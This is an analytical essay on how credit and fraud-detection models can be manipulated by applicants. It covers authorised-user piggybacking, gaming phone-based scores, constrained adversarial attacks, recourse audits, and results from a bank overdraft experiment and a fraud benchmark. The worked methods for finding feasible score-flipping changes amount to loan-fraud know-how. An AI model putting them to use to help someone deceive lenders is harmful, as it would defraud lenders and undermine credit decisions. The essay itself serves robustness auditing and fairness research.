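In the United States, a borrower can add an old account to her credit file without waiting for it to age, even though account age seems the safest candidate for a one-way feature. A cardholder can name her as an authorised user, who may use the account without being liable for its debts. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that the bureau then adds the account's whole history to her file, however recently she joined. From 2007, companies sold this status to strangers, who received the history but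 not the card or the account number.

The practice grew out of federal regulations adopted because women had complained that joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. The regulations require lenders to consider accounts on which an applicant is an authorised user if the accounts belong to the applicant's spouse. Credit bureau files generally don't show which authorised users are spouses, so scoring models traditionally counted all authorised-user accounts alike.

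Avery and colleagues simulated a purchase for each of 232,467 people, using a scoring model that the Federal Reserve had built to resemble commercial ones. They took credit files from June 2003 and added to each a card opened in March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. For someone who had opened her first account a year earlier, the age of her oldest account would rise from one year to sixteen. If she owed $900 on a limit of $1,500, counting both cards together would cut her utilisation from 60 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

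Scores in that model are percentiles from 0 to 100. The average gain was 6.9 points, but people with less than two years of credit history gained 22.4, from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of the 56,000 subprime borrowers moved to near-prime, but only 7.9 per cent of those with two or more delinquencies in the past two years did. So the purchase contradicts the usual assumption about account age, but it helps borrowers with recent missed payments much less.

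These figures are close to the most a buyer could gain, since the simulated card was at the 90th percentile for both age and limit. Kireev and colleagues assume that each round of piggybacking moves a score halfway to the maximum. In the simulation, the scores of people with short histories moved just over a third of the way, and the average borrower's score moved much less. The comparison is rough because the two scores use different scales, but the assumption seems to overstate the attacker's gain.

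A lender can't treat an authorised-user account as a sign of cheating, because most authorised users didn't buy that status. Over a third of the people in the sample already had at least one such account, and these accounts changed their scores by an average of only 0.49 points. Many young people now get the same status from a parent for free. Money, a personal-finance publication, reports that about 16 per cent of 21-year-olds are authorised users and that the status raises young borrowers' credit scores by 22 to 42 points on the ordinary scale, where people in their twenties average about 680.

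A scoring model can exclude accounts on which the borrower is only an authorised user. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without authorised-user information, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell from 57.1 to 57.0. Some commercial scores exclude these accounts, while the company behind the FICO score chose to give them less weight. Account age is therefore harder to change under some scoring models than others, even for the same borrower.

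### What people do when they know the rule

Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants partly on how they use their phones, which applicants can change quickly. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that imitated these lenders' products and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. In some weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for changing one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings (about $2.50).

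People changed their phone use within the week. Each extra US cent offered per text led to about 25 more texts, and each extra cent offered per person called during working hours led to about 0.5 more people called. The team describes the response as significant for every behaviour in its main comparison, but the result for missed incoming calls, which also depend on somebody else ringing, could easily be chance (p = 0.126).

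Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. Outgoing communication is easier to manipulate than incoming, and texts are easier than calls. Simple averages are easier to shift than complicated statistics such as the variation in call length. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. When the team told participants how the decision rule worked, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average.

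The researchers paid participants cash because regulations prevented them from making loans, and they began by teaching participants how to change their phone behaviour. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of what people can do in a week, but it provides little evidence of how many borrowers do so unprompted. There are signs that some do. A survey from Kenya and Tanzania, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts.

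*Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, reports that some borrowers change the SIM cards that identify them, which can also leave their history behind, or refinance one digital loan by borrowing elsewhere. Lenders have responded by adding new data about consumer behaviour. A list of immutable features drawn up for last year's model may not fit this year's, because both the inputs and the borrowers' habits have changed.

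### The attacker and the time available

Björkegren and colleagues raise a general objection to sorting features into safe and unsafe ones. A modeller who does so assumes that changing a safe feature is infinitely expensive and that changing an unsafe one is free, while people can change most behaviours at some cost. The objection is sound, but researchers who lack prices can still improve on a single list by saying whom it describes and how long that person has:

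| Assumed attacker | What she can change |
|---|---|
| Applicant filling in a form today | Amount, term and purpose; also income, employment, home ownership and postcode where the lender doesn't check them |
| Applicant with six months to prepare | The same, plus card balances, utilisation and the number of accounts |
| Applicant with a helpful relative or a paid service | Account age and total limits as well, once the bureau updates its file |
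| Applicant under another identity | The whole history, replaced by whatever comes with the new identity |
| Dishonest intermediary or intruder | Any field that passes through that person's hands, possibly including the grade |

For every attacker except the last, the lender still computes the ratio, instalment, rate and grade, so a test should recompute them where possible.

### Lies, real changes and errors

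The same new value can also have different causes. Suppose an applicant's recorded income rises from $64,000 to $80,000 between two applications. She may have lied, which is gaming, or found a better job, which is improvement, and checking her payslips might distinguish the two. An employee may also have accidentally typed the wrong number.

Buying authorised-user status on someone else's credit account adds no false entry to the buyer's file, but it doesn't improve the buyer's finances either. The account exists and the bureau reports it accurately, so verification won't help. The lender has to decide whether to give the account any weight.

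Data errors need a separate test, because a mistake can harm the applicant as easily as help her. The Lending Club extract contains a debt-to-income ratio of 9,999, which looks like a placeholder, and a utilisation of 892 per cent. Niewzwaag and colleagues include random noise that pushes values to their extremes, which they present as an approximation of either crude manipulation or poor data quality. It approximates poor data quality better, because it increased the number of predicted defaults, which no applicant would want. But they add the noise only to fields an applicant could manipulate, and a faulty data feed can corrupt any column.

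## How immutable and monotone features change the minimal distance

Suppose a lender scores applications on past delinquencies, income and loan amount, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Two linear models weight these features differently:

| | Delinquencies | Income | Loan amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

An applicant falls 0.65 short of approval under two models, A and B. Model A relies mostly on her payment record, while Model B uses only her income and the loan she wants.

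The L2 norm of the weights is √(1.44 + 0.16 + 0.09) = 1.3 for Model A and √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 for Model B. The unconstrained L2 distance to the boundary is therefore 0.5 for Model A and 0.65 for Model B, so Model A looks more fragile.

The nearest change under Model A lowers delinquencies by 0.46, raises income by 0.15 and cuts the loan by 0.12. The fall in delinquencies supplies 85 per cent of the gain in score, but it is the only part she can't carry out, because the missed payments are in the bureau's file. With delinquencies fixed, she can change only income and the loan, whose weights are 0.4 and −0.3. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.5, so the distance rises to 0.65/0.5 = 1.3. Under Model B, the distance stays at 0.65.

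Now suppose her income can rise by at most 1, because the lender would question a larger claim, and the loan can fall by at most 0.6, because a smaller one wouldn't cover her purchase. Under Model A, changing both by the maximum raises her score by 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58, which is less than the 0.65 she needs. No allowed change gets her the loan, so the distance is infinite. Under Model B, the nearest change (income up 0.39, loan down 0.52) is within the limits, so the distance stays the same.

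| Allowed changes | Distance, Model A | Distance, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Delinquencies fixed | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Delinquencies fixed, income and loan limited | infinite | 0.65 |

The ranking of the models reverses when delinquencies are held fixed. How often this happens with real models has to be measured.

In any linear model without limits on the mutable features, fixing some features multiplies the L2 distance by

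‖w‖₂ / ‖w_M‖₂,

where w holds all the weights and w_M only those on mutable features. For Model A, the factor is 1.3/0.5 = 2.6. It is the same for every rejected applicant, so fixing a feature can't change which applicants lie closest to the boundary of a given linear model. It can change which of two models looks safer, because each model has its own factor.

A small change in the limit on how far a feature can move can change the minimal distance abruptly. Under Model A, allowing income to rise by 1.2 standard deviations instead of 1 reduces the distance from infinity to 1.32. An infinite distance is therefore only as reliable as the limit behind it, and an analyst who reports one should also report how far the limit would have to move to make the distance finite, which here is 0.175 standard deviations of income.

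### One-way features

The applicant can add a delinquency by missing a payment, but she can't remove one at will. In a linear model, a one-way rule like this doesn't affect the minimal distance if moving the feature in the permitted direction improves her score, because the nearest change already goes that way. Account age would be an example in a model that gives older accounts a higher score. If moving in the permitted direction lowers her score, the rule has the same effect on the distance as making the feature immutable. This is the case for delinquencies under Model A.

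With boosted trees, raising a feature can improve the score over part of its range and worsen it elsewhere. An analyst therefore has to search the values in the permitted direction instead of holding the feature fixed.

A one-way feature also becomes immutable once it reaches the end of its range. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example with two yes-or-no features, whether an applicant has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Both can only change from no to yes. Of 150 applicants, 42 already have a yes for both, and 27 of those 42 would default, so the most accurate model rejects the whole group. None of the 42 can change the decision, including the 15 who would have repaid.

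Kothari and colleagues call a one-way rule "monotonicity", which is easy to confuse with the term "monotone model". Applicants can change a one-way feature in only one direction. A model is monotone in a feature if its risk score can move in only one direction as that feature rises, whichever way applicants can change it. Income under Model B can go up or down, so it isn't one-way, but the model is monotone in it.

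### The most favourable corner

Suppose a model's approval score is monotone in every mutable feature, in a known direction, and each of those features has its own limits, which don't depend on the others. The most favourable corner of the allowed region can then be found directly. There, features that raise the score when they increase are at their upper limits, features that raise it when they decrease are at their lower limits, and immutable features are unchanged.

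Moving the mutable features of any other allowed application to the corner, one at a time, never lowers the approval score, so no allowed application scores higher than the corner. Evaluating the model once, at the corner, is therefore enough to determine whether a flip exists. If the model approves the corner, the corner is itself a successful change, and if it rejects the corner, it rejects everything the applicant could submit.

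For the applicant above, the corner is income up 1 and loan down 0.6. This change raises the Model A score by 0.58, which is not enough for approval. Under Model B the gain is 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08, and the applicant is approved. The same test works on a monotone boosted model with hundreds of trees, which has no gradient for gradient attacks to use and may take an exact solver hours. If the applicant can also change the loan's purpose, the analyst evaluates the corner once for each purpose on the form.

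Evaluating the model at the corner shows whether the distance is finite, but not how large it is. For the L-infinity norm, the analyst can find the size with a few more evaluations. A budget of ε caps each feature's change at ε, which leaves a smaller region with its own corner. By testing the corner for each budget, the analyst can repeatedly halve the range of possible budgets, and ten evaluations narrow a range of 1 to about 0.001. Under Model B, this procedure converges to 0.464. It doesn't work for the L2 norm, because a larger change in income leaves less of the budget for changing the loan amount.

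The corner test is reliable only when each feature's limits are independent of the other features. Suppose the lender checks payroll records for smaller loans, so the applicant can overstate her income only if she keeps the larger loan. Under Model B, she can now gain 0.6 from income or 0.48 from the loan, but not both. Neither reaches the 0.65 she needs, so her distance is infinite. The corner test would still report a flip, because it evaluates an application that nobody can submit, with both the smaller loan and the inflated income.

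Ignoring relational constraints can only overstate the options, since these constraints never add any. So if the model rejects the corner when they are ignored, it also rejects every feasible application. This holds only if each feature's limits cover every value it could take, including values that result from changes to other features. If a test treats the debt-to-income ratio as fixed when a false income would lower it, the corner is in the wrong place, and the model could reject it but still accept a feasible application.

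On real data, adding rules that link features can greatly reduce the share of rejected applicants who appear able to get approved. Kothari and colleagues audited a logistic regression trained on the HELOC data. When their test enforced only one-way and whole-number rules, about 99 per cent of rejected applicants seemed to have some change that would get them approved. With all the rules in force, including the linked ones, 77.8 per cent did. Under one linked rule, for example, an applicant who moves past the three-year mark since her last late payment must also have three more years of account history.

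### Why monotone does not mean hard to manipulate

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction in which a feature can move the score, but not how far. A model that approved everyone with a stated income above $50,000 would be monotone, and anyone could fool it by overstating their income. Model B is monotone in both features it uses, and it is the easier of the two models to manipulate.

Monotonicity can even help a dishonest applicant. She can tell which way to lie without access to the model, and exaggerating more can't hurt her chances unless someone verifies her claims.

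A one-way feature protects a lender when the model never rewards a change in the permitted direction. For example, an applicant can add late payments to her record but not remove them, so she cannot gain by changing that field if the model never treats late payments as a benefit. Ordinary models can violate this condition unless it is enforced. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) trained logistic regressions on the Give Me Some Credit data and listed the smallest changes that would get a rejected 28-year-old approved. For one model, the listed changes included raising her credit utilisation from 35.89 to 36.63 per cent. For another, the only listed option was to replace a payment 30 to 59 days late with one 60 to 89 days late.

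Logistic regression on untransformed features is always monotone in each feature, so the problem in these cases was the direction of the relationship. Lenders who impose monotonicity on boosted trees choose the direction themselves, based on economic reasoning.

### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

Koklev measured the accuracy that lenders give up for such constraints, using five datasets and three boosting libraries. Each constrained model has an unconstrained twin with the same data split and the same range of settings to choose from. The "price of monotonicity" is the percentage by which ROC AUC falls:

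| Dataset | Constrained features | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |

These reductions are relative, so a reduction of 0.1 per cent would take an AUC of 0.7 to 0.6993. The largest for any single library was 2.9 per cent, on the Polish data, where the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) also worsened by about 13 per cent. The German result could easily be due to chance, since the test set has only 300 loans.

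Koklev also reversed the constraints, so that a higher income, for example, had to raise the predicted risk. AUC then fell by 8.6 per cent on average, and by 21.2 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. With the correct directions in the same library, the average fall was 0.9 per cent. So the constraints do restrict the model, and the directions chosen from economic reasoning mostly match the data.

The benchmark is good evidence that a large consumer lender can make features monotone with almost no loss of predictive performance. Koklev measured only how well the models rank borrowers and predict probabilities, and attacked none of them, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they are robust. The corner test also wouldn't apply to all of the models as they stand. On Lending Club, only one constraint makes risk rise with a feature, so the loan amount and the debt-to-income ratio, both of which an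 applicant can influence, can't both have such a constraint.

### Glitches in tree ensembles

Without monotonicity, the nearest successful change can exist only because of a quirk in the model. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies glitches, where the output jumps one way and then back as a single feature rises. A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle, where the output at x is higher than at both neighbours or lower than at both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺, so a tall, narrow spike counts as large.

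Suppose one tree in a boosted model adds 0.3 to the score when income passes $65,000, and another subtracts 0.4 when it passes $66,000. An applicant who earns $64,000 and is 0.2 short of approval gets the loan if she claims $65,500 but not if she claims $70,000. She is only $1,000 from the boundary, yet an income above $66,000 would not help her. If she can claim at most $80,000, the corner test checks only that figure, which is rejected, and so wrongly rules out approval.

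A model can't have a glitch in a feature it is monotone in, because its score never reverses direction as that feature increases. For non-monotone tree ensembles, Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether a glitch of a given size exists is NP-complete, even when no tree is more than four levels deep. Their tool can still handle sizeable models by extending the programme that Kantchelian and colleagues wrote for exact distances. It found glitches in nearly every model they tried, including in all 16 features of a company-bankruptcy model with 200 trees.

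None of the models scores consumer loans, and the threshold for counting a glitch was low. Glitches are much rarer than short distances. Around sampled cases for an ordinary diabetes model, the team found 352 places where a small change flipped the prediction and only 15 glitches. In 349 of the 352, the training data also contained nearby cases with opposite outcomes, so a boundary was expected there. Most short distances in a credit model probably also occur simply because a cut-off has to fall somewhere.

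### Applicants whom no allowed change can get approved

The infinite distance under Model A has a counterpart in research on recourse, which asks whether a rejected person can do anything to obtain a different decision. Ustun and colleagues look for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x),

where A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with features x. With distance as the cost, this is the constrained distance. If the problem has no solution, the person has no recourse.

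Ustun and colleagues prove a few simple results for linear models, two of which the worked example illustrates. If every feature is unbounded and the model uses at least one mutable feature, everyone has recourse, as the applicant did under Model A before the limits were added. If every feature is bounded and at least one is immutable, some people may have no recourse. They recommend loose limits, so that an audit doesn't find that people lack recourse merely because the analyst was strict. Loose limits will allow some absurd changes to count as recourse, but their high cost makes them easy to spot.

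Under Model A, no change within the applicant's limits would get her approved. If i is the change in income and m is the change in loan amount, approval requires 0.4i − 0.3m ≥ 0.65. Her limits are i ≤ 1 and −m ≤ 0.6. Multiplying the first limit by 0.4 and the second by 0.3, then adding them, gives 0.4i − 0.3m ≤ 0.58, which contradicts the requirement. By Farkas' lemma, every set of linear inequalities with no solution has a combination of this kind that produces a contradiction.

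*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the lemma to find regions where a linear model leaves everyone stuck. Its program searches for the largest box, meaning a range for each feature, that has such a proof. The program needs the model, the rules and a description of possible applicants, but no data, which suits lending because public datasets often omit rejected applicants. Under Model A, if everyone faced the same limits, every applicant more than 0.58 short of approval would be stuck, whether or not anyone like her appeared in the data.

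Kothari and colleagues handle models of any kind by listing every point an applicant can reach. Their program finds the smallest permitted action, records where it leads, forbids that action and repeats until no permitted actions are left. If the model rejects every point on the list, the applicant's distance is provably infinite. When no rule links two features, the program can list their options separately and then combine the lists, so five options for one feature and four for the other give 20 points from nine entries. The method requires each feature to have a finite number of values, so the team first divided continuous features into bands.

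The table shows the share of rejected applicants for whom no permitted change led to approval:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The rules, such as that age can't decrease, were meant to apply to everyone. Real people face further obstacles, so these shares are probably too low for honest applicants.

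These constraints are a poorer guide to what a dishonest applicant could do. Kothari and colleagues' audit of German Credit treats the loan amount and duration as immutable, although applicants choose both. Ustun and colleagues had earlier let both change on the same data, and one of their lists of changes includes cutting a woman's loan from 7,432 to 3,684 and shortening it from 36 months to 25. (Berk Ustun is an author of both papers.) The later audit therefore leaves out options for an applicant who can ask for less or claim a more skilled job than she has. But someone who needs the money this week has fewer options than the audit allows, because some of its permitted changes take years.

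Kothari and colleagues point out that the same test serves both purposes with different lists of actions. An analyst lists real changes to find people shut out of credit, and changes a cheat could make to find openings for fraud. Infinite distances are a bad result in the first test but a good one in the second, and so is Model A's reliance on past delinquencies. In an audit of credit-card data, Ustun and colleagues traced missing recourse to a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for *recent* defaults. That would turn an immutable feature into one that improves with time, which would give honest borrowers a way to regain access to credit without helping someone trying to cheat quickly.

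An applicant's minimal distance can sometimes be shown to be finite without querying the model. Suppose 5 per cent of the good borrowers in a dataset lie at points the applicant could reach. Any model that wrongly rejects fewer than 5 per cent of good borrowers must approve at least one of those points, so she has recourse under all such models. Kothari and colleagues prove this by counting. A model that rejected every point she could reach would wrongly reject at least 5 per cent of good borrowers.

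### What averages over successful attacks leave out

A single infinite distance makes the average infinite, so studies often average only over the attacks that succeeded. Suppose that under one model 80 of 100 rejected applicants have an infinite distance and the other 20 have a distance of 0.4, while under a second model all 100 have a distance of 0.65. The averages over successful attacks are 0.4 and 0.65, so the first model looks more fragile, even though 80 of its 100 applicants can't flip the decision at all.

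The same average can make an improvement look like a setback. If half of the applicants are at a distance of 0.4 and half at 1.3, the mean is 0.85. If a new document check makes the longer changes impossible, only the applicants at 0.4 still count toward the mean, so it falls to 0.4 even though nobody has moved closer to approval.

Ustun and colleagues report such results more carefully than most, giving both the share of people with recourse and the size of the change those people needed. They varied the L1 penalty, which removes features from a logistic regression. As the penalty grew, the median change needed nearly doubled, while the number of people with recourse fell. The median covers only people with recourse, so it would not have shown that fall on its own.

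A median over all rejected applicants, with the stuck ones counted as infinite, stays finite as long as fewer than half are stuck. A curve showing the share of decisions that flip at each budget is better, because it levels off at the share of applicants whose distance is finite, and the gap above it shows the share who are stuck.

Both remedies assume that the analyst can distinguish an infinite distance from a failed search. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a popular program that suggests changes that rejected applicants could make, on the boosted HELOC model. DiCE found no change for 42.7 per cent of them. About half of these people had no recourse, and the rest had a permitted change that DiCE missed. An analyst who recorded every failure as an infinite distance would have roughly doubled the share of applicants counted as having no recourse.

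### How scaling changes the distance

The worked example measures features in standard deviations, and a different scale would give different distances. In the raw Lending Club incomes from Niewzwaag and colleagues, 0.1 of the range is about $870,000, while 0.1 of a standard deviation is about $6,200. Studies may filter outliers first, which narrows the gap. If a filter removed all incomes above $250,000, 0.1 of the range would be at most $25,000.

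Scaling also affects which change counts as the smallest. If Model B's features have the standard deviations of income and loan amount in those data, its nearest change, 0.39 on income and −0.52 on the loan, means claiming about $24,000 more income and borrowing about $4,300 less. Rescaling both features by their raw ranges leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but the nearest change becomes an extra $66,600 of income and a loan $13 smaller, and the distance drops from 0.65 to 0.008. This happens because a single income of $8.7 million stretches the income range, so even large changes in income count as small distances.

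Model A, with delinquencies fixed, is twice as far from the boundary as Model B when distance is measured in standard deviations, but only one and a half times as far when it is measured on the raw ranges, so even the ratio between two models depends on the scale.

Ustun and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring changes in percentiles. Their audit measure is the largest percentile shift in any one feature, so a value of 0.25 means that the applicant must move some feature past at least a quarter of the population. A shift of 25 percentiles from the median in the Lending Club figures raises income from $64,000 to $90,000, or cuts a loan from $12,000 to $8,000. That one extreme income hardly affects these numbers. Equal percentile shifts still count as equally hard unless an expert says otherwise, and typing a false income is no harder at the 90th percentile than at the 50th.

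### Equal distances, different odds

The minimal distance measures how far a case is from the nearest point where the decision flips. Whether a random error flips the decision also depends on how much of the surrounding space lies across the boundary and how likely an error is to land there. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue for measuring the probability that a realistic error changes the decision. They model the errors for each case, draw many samples and count how often the prediction flips.

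Suppose a lender approves an application only if income is above one threshold and the loan amount is below another. One approved applicant clears the income threshold by 0.5 and the loan threshold by a wide margin, while another clears both by 0.5. Both are the same distance from the boundary. If each field carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first applicant has a 16 per cent chance of losing her approval and the second has a 29 per cent chance, because an error in either field can cause her to be rejected.

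Linear models have no such corners or curves, but Scher and Trügler note that equal distances can still mislead when the errors differ between cases. For example, two applicants might both be 0.65 short under Model B. One is salaried, and the error in her recorded income has a standard deviation of 0.2. The other is self-employed, and her income error has a standard deviation of 1. If the loan amounts are exact, a chance error would practically never get the first applicant approved, but it would get the second approved about 14 per cent of the time.

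Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on data about iris flowers, radar signals and fog at Graz airport, and found that the measures ranked the robustness of predictions somewhat differently. They didn't test credit data, where the main difficulty would be estimating the size of the errors in each field. Sampling also becomes impractical with many features.

Their argument concerns accidental errors, whereas an attacker searches for a change that works. An attacker who can query a boosted model repeatedly could find and exploit a narrow glitch that a typing error would rarely hit. But accidental errors can also make changes that an attacker can't, as when a clerk misrecords a delinquency that no applicant could erase. If all three fields in the worked example carry independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, Model A wrongly flips the applicant's decision 16 per cent of the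 time and Model B 10 per cent. The unconstrained distances of 0.5 and 0.65 rank the two models correctly for that risk, but the constrained distances reverse the order.

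## Whether unconstrained attacks overstate fragility

For any one applicant, an unconstrained attack overstates fragility only when the perturbation budget is at least her unconstrained distance but less than her constrained distance. With a smaller budget, no change can flip the decision, feasible or not. With a larger budget, some feasible change can flip it, so the model is vulnerable at that budget even if the attack itself produced an impossible record.

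The two linear models from the previous section can illustrate this. The applicant falls 0.65 short under both. In the L-infinity norm, a budget of ε can raise a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. For Model A, which relies mostly on past delinquencies, that sum is 1.9 if an attack may change everything and 0.7 if delinquencies are fixed, so her distances are 0.34 and 0.93. Model B uses only income and loan amount. Its sum is 1.4 and her distance is 0.46 either way. If nothing else limits her income or loan amount, attacks give these results:

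| Budget | Model A, any change | Model A, delinquencies fixed | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| 0.5 | flip | no flip | flip |
| 1 | flip | flip | flip |

The unconstrained attack gives a false alarm only for Model A, and only at the middle budget.

Researchers seldom know either distance and have only the records that an attack produced. Counting every flip is a mistake if some come from impossible records, since no applicant could submit them. It is also a mistake to discard the invalid flips and declare the model safe, because a valid record might still work. Suppose an attack gets an applicant approved by lowering her loan request to $10,000 but leaves the old instalment in place, so a filter discards the record. The model might well approve her with the correct instalment too, and she can submit that application simply by asking for less money.

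The number of flips that remain after filtering out invalid changes is a lower bound on the number of cases a valid attack could flip. The number before filtering is an upper bound only if the attack finds every flip within its budget, which gradient attacks can't guarantee.

### The Luxembourg bank experiment

In 2020, Ghamizi and colleagues tested the overdraft system at BGL BNP Paribas with three attacks that ignored the bank's rules. The system, a random forest of 500 trees, decided 80 per cent of test requests correctly. Since a forest has no gradient, the team trained a neural network to imitate its decisions and ran projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the imitation. The third attack, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues designed for single decision trees, needs no gradient. It visits a tree's nodes and changes the inputs they test until the tree's output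 flips. The team applied it to one tree after another until the forest's decision changed.

| Attack | Model attacked | Decisions flipped | Valid flips | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | Random forest | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD | Imitation network | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Imitation network | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

The size of the changes doesn't explain why all of them were invalid, since PGD's were tiny and still broke the rules. Papernot's attack made much larger changes, with an average distance of 10.64. The team defines its features on a scale from 0 to 1, so two of the bank's 46-feature records can be at most √46, or about 6.8, apart. If the distances use that scale, the attack often pushed values outside their permitted ranges.

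A valid share of zero is also less surprising when one field must equal a formula of several others, because an attack that changes each column separately will almost always break the equation, if only by a little. The result shows that the flipped requests were unusable as they stood, but not how much they would have to change to become valid.

The team then looked for valid attacks, starting from 4,000 requests that the system had correctly rejected. Two simple methods failed. One was Papernot's attack with added checks, so that it left immutable fields alone and updated dependent ones. The other was a genetic search guided by the rules alone. CoEvA2, with all four of the objectives described earlier, did find valid attacks:

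| Method | Obeyed the rules | Flipped the decision | Did both | Did both with an overdraft above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot with rule checks | 0.20% | 25.85% | 0% | 0% |
| Genetic search, rules only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| CoEvA2 | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| CoEvA2 without the overdraft objective | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the 4,000 starting requests. About 340 of those requests led to a valid approval of a sizeable overdraft, and together they produced more than 13,000 different valid records. But a bank that stopped after the second row would have seen five attacks produce no valid flip, and might reasonably have concluded that its rules kept it safe.

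The answer also depends on what the attacker wants. Requiring an overdraft above 1,000 currency units roughly halves CoEvA2's success rate, from 17.2 to 8.45 per cent. Without the overdraft objective, slightly more requests led to a valid flip, but none was for more than 1,000. The bank would care far more about the 8.45 per cent, though the 17.2 per cent also covers attackers who only want a small payment to go through.

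The success rates of about 75 or 80 per cent without the rules and 8.45 per cent with them aren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't measure how much the rules reduce the bank's fragility. The unconstrained attacks started from every request that the system had decided correctly, including approvals, and a fraudster gains nothing by turning an approval into a rejection. Two of the three unconstrained attacks were also run on the imitation of the forest, and it is unclear from the description whether their success rates count changes in the forest's own decisions.

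The distances are also hard to compare. CoEvA2's valid requests lay about 0.9 from the originals, against 0.10 for PGD and 0.37 for Carlini-Wagner. This two- to ninefold gap can't be attributed to the rules alone, because CoEvA2 attacked a different model, could change only 16 features, and aimed to enlarge the overdraft, which by itself moves a request further from the original. A fair comparison would measure the smallest change that flips the decision, with and without the rules, on the same forest for the same requests.

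The bank experiment shows that both errors occur in practice. Counting every flip as a success would have included thousands of requests that nobody could submit. Filtering those out would have given a success rate of zero, even though valid requests could fool the system.

### One model under four tests

FraudBench, the August 2026 benchmark from Zeng and colleagues, removes most of these mismatches. It attacks the same neural network, with the same data and budget, in four ways: without rules, with post-hoc filtering of the results, with projection after every attack step, and with projection plus a mutability mask, which freezes every field the assumed attacker can't change.

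The attack is CAPGD, the adaptive gradient method described earlier, with ten steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Numeric features are in standard deviations, so 0.1 would be about $840 of loan amount on the Lending Club figures given earlier. Zeng and colleagues use a tenth of each dataset and test on a fifth of that, or about 26,800 loans from LCLD. The counts are averages over three runs, so they can be fractions. A flip is any change of decision, so the counts may include good borrowers whom the attack made look risky.

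The other three datasets concern card fraud. IEEE-CIS contains online transactions, Sparkov contains simulated ones, and CCFD contains real ones whose features are too heavily anonymised for any rules to apply. "Clean" in the table means before any attack.

| Measure | LCLD | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov | CCFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, clean | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 | 0.683 |
| PR-AUC, unconstrained | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.598 |
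| PR-AUC, filtered | 0.306 | 0.433 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| PR-AUC, projection | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.440 | – |
| PR-AUC, projection and mask | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 | – |
| Valid flips, unconstrained or filtered | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid flips, projection | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 | – |
| Valid flips, projection and mask | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 | – |

On LCLD, filtering out invalid examples after the attack leaves fewer than four valid flips and a PR-AUC almost equal to the clean one. This result greatly overstates the model's robustness, because the same attack produces more than 2,800 valid flips, about a tenth of the test loans, when the constraints are applied during the attack.

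The PR-AUC after filtering does not measure robustness. Zeng and colleagues warn against comparing it with the others and say they remove invalid records before calculating it. But almost no attacked records were valid on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, so removing the invalid ones would have left almost nothing to score. The reported values match the clean ones to three decimal places, which suggests that the calculation restored the original records. If so, a high value after filtering means only that the attack produced few valid records.

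The constant 0.105 on LCLD also needs careful interpretation, because PR-AUC has a floor that depends on how common bad outcomes are. If a fifth of loans go bad, a model that ranked every bad loan as safer than every good one would score about 0.107. (The small difference between 0.107 and 0.105 probably comes from how the program calculates the area.) Both the unconstrained attack and the attack with projection and a mask therefore made the ranking about as bad as it could be. We can't tell from the equal scores whether the rules made the attacker's task harder, since the scores might have differed at a smaller budget. But at this budget, a changed loan that obeys the benchmark's rules can damage the ranking as much as one that ignores them.

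### Why a mask can raise the number of valid flips

On LCLD, adding a mask raised the number of valid flips from 2,071 to 2,832, even though a mask restricts the attacker's options. With projection alone, 73.2 per cent of flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. With the mask, all 2,832 flips were valid. The attack therefore flipped almost the same number of decisions in both tests, but without the mask about a quarter of the flips broke the rules.

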